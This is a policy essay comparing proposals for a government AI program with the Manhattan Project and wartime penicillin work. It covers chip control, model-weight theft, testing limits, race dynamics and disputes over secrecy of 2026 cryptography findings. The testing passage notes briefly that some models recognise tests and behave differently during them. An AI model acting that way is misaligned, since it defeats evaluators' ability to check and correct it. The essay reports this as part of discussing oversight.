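| State of the science | Theory could predict much of the result | The drug worked, but nobody knew its structure | Training methods work, but developers cannot fully predict a model's behavior |
| Scarce inputs | Uranium-235 and plutonium | Tanks and people who could run them | Advanced chips, electricity and skilled researchers |
| Users | One army | The armed forces, then hospitals | Armed forces, companies and the public at once |
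| Making one more | Several kilograms of new plutonium, or more uranium-235 | Another batch | Copying a file |
| Who was ahead | Government-funded university laboratories | The Oxford group and drug companies | Private companies |

OSRD mainly applied existing knowledge, so its approach suits AI problems whose science is already developed. Engineers know a good deal about protecting computers from theft, for example, and money and urgency would help them do it faster. Making sure that a very capable model will do what its developers intend is more like synthesizing penicillin, a problem that wartime chemists failed to solve, than like building a factory.

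Scarce materials gave the wartime governments a way to control the bomb. Ord reports that the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war, though low-grade ore was too common for this to last. Advanced chips may be easier to control than ore because they have to be manufactured, and only a few companies can do that. Controlling chips would limit who can train or run a large model, but it wouldn't stop someone from stealing one.

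A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about four and a half hours. Soviet spies obtained the design of the implosion bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed years to make the plutonium. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. Secrecy about finished models therefore protects more than secrecy about the bomb's design did, and a single leak would do more damage.

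A government takeover of the AI companies would be awkward because they have so many users. The Army could keep every atomic bomb, but hospitals, schools and businesses already depend on the same models that interest the armed forces. After a takeover, the government would have to decide who kept access when computing power ran short, much as Chester Keefer's committee decided which patients received penicillin.

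A government AI program would also have to bargain with the people who already have the expertise. *A New Endless Frontier* (SCSP 2026), a newsletter from a Washington policy group, reports that OSRD's work involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists by October 1941, and that industry now holds the frontier tools. In his column *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), the historian Adam Tooze (2026) traces AI to the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. He notes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential dangers and asked for regulation, people immediately suspected them of protecting their market position. OSRD depended on the wartime drug companies' help even though they had similar conflicts of interest.

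The precedents are most worrying when it comes to testing. Xenon stopped the Hanford reactor within hours, while the people who could fix it were there. Other wartime failures took months or decades to appear, and AI could fail either way. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations. A test of 100,000 conversations would have about a 90 percent chance of missing it, but a billion conversations with the public would produce about 1,000 cases. Developers have also found that some models can recognize a test and behave differently during it, a problem that nobody testing a drug or a reactor had to face.

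A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly once someone notices the harm, as doctors could stop giving Atabrine. If the company has published the weights, it cannot get them back, which makes the case closer to that of DDT.

### Should a government take over?

The best argument for a central program is that no company can protect its models from a foreign intelligence service as well as a government could. Private companies currently secure and police themselves. A single program could also slow down to fix a problem without losing ground to an American competitor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes a version aimed at safety, in which companies with security clearances would do the most dangerous research and every AI company under US jurisdiction would follow rules on disclosing risky results. It argues that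 nobody yet understands well how powerful systems could escape control, and that continued testing would improve that understanding.

Los Alamos offers some support for allowing open discussion inside a secret program. Its scientists could talk freely behind a guarded fence, but the most damaging Soviet spies were behind it too. The atomic programs also show how hard it is to object from inside. The people who approved plutonium injections, ignored exposure limits at Mayak and hid the Penney report had official authority to keep the facts from those affected. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal to strengthen a presidential order on frontier AI, argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions. A secret program would make that principle harder to follow, since few people outside it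 could see the evidence.

Opponents argue that a crash program would start or worsen a race. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* accepts that the bomb gave the United States unmatched influence. But the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and even. If Chinese leaders believed that an American program was about to give the United States a decisive advantage, they would have good reason to speed up their own program, steal the American work or try to sabotage it.

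Stalin's response to Hiroshima supports this argument, and so does the wartime race with Germany, which the Americans continued after the Germans had dropped out. The Commission's critics have objected that it, too, offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI. Still, companies are already competing, so a government program could hardly start a race from nothing. In his 2022 comparison, Ord stressed that the world was not on the brink of total war and that the new technologies were not weapons. The White House now declares that the United States is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it.

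How much worse a program would make things depends partly on what it did. A rival would have less to fear from a program that spent its money on guarding and testing models than from one devoted to "racing to" AGI. But if the program is secret, a rival may not be able to tell which kind it is.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison with the bomb has misdirected policy, and wants to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. But she finds one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She notes that the harm would come later, when other people misused the model, and no nuclear decision resembles releasing a tool that anyone can use and improve.

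VandeHei's reporting complicates her account, because the government has apparently already blocked some releases, which is a real check on the companies. But the NSA works in secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether its staff looked for the right dangers. VandeHei considers the NSA's involvement smart and proactive, and says it is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models in this way.

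A third possibility is to copy OSRD and fund many projects at once. Gross and Sampat think this model suits acute crises in which dozens of problems need research at the same time. They argue that the US government focused too narrowly on vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. The vaccine effort met its aims, but one agency managing a wider set of projects might have done better. AI also raises many separate problems, including protecting model weights, detecting biological misuse and replacing weak encryption. A government could fund rival approaches to each without taking over any company, and universities could publish much of the work.

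Gross and Sampat also warn against copying the wartime model too closely. The country has far more research institutions than in 1940, and its politics are more divided. AI also presents a further difficulty because contracts bind only those who choose to sign them. OSRD did not need to restrain its contractors, because the threat came from enemy countries. A portfolio of grants could produce better safety methods, but it could not make a leading company use them or delay its work until they were ready. Genesis, with 342 participating institutions, comes closest to this model today, but it funds the use of AI in science rather than research on controlling AI.

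### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A secrecy dispute like those of wartime is already under way. Encryption protects bank transfers, messages and passwords with mathematical problems that would take too long to solve. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, according to a joint statement with OpenAI published on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which NIST designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

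The statement did not name the affected algorithms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they have also restricted access to the research and moved up their own switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

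*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the agency asked both companies to stop the work, not just keep quiet about their methods, and to confine anything further to a small team coordinating with it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They also described draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the NSA a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements.

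Keeping a method of breaking encryption secret is a different choice from stopping the research. Secrecy gives people time to replace the weak encryption, but only until someone else finds the same weakness. If the chance of that is 10 percent a month, the chance that it has happened is 47 percent after six months and 92 percent after two years. A company that replaces its encryption within six months therefore benefits much more from the secrecy than one that takes two years. Nobody can protect messages that a spy has already recorded, since the spy can decrypt them whenever a method becomes available.

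A pause on research is harder to justify, but there is a serious case for it. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, and China could not steal a method that nobody had discovered. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, defended the government's role, calling encryption a special case in which the government has an unusually strong interest.

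*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers trust a system because skilled people have tried to break it and failed. If American researchers stop trying, they will not know which other systems need replacing, while foreign researchers remain free to find out. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

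The time lost may also matter. One of Reuters's sources estimated that Anthropic lost nearly two months, and noted that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. That comparison exaggerates the loss, because the pause covers only cryptography and the 90-day estimate is for models in general. But if a Chinese laboratory is near the same discoveries, two months is a large part of the time defenders have.

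The wartime record gives Goldwasser's argument some support. When prominent Americans stopped publishing, Soviet physicists guessed that an American bomb program existed. The NSA's public warning on December 2 similarly showed other researchers that there was something to find. The government could not have avoided this if it wanted banks and hospitals to hurry, but the warning makes independent discovery more likely and a long pause less useful.

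The draft rules could also repeat an old injustice. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it, much as British scientists lost access to data from plants they had helped design. In 1945 the Patent Office ended most of its wartime secrecy orders by setting a single release date. Neither the companies nor the NSA has announced a similar date for the cryptography findings.
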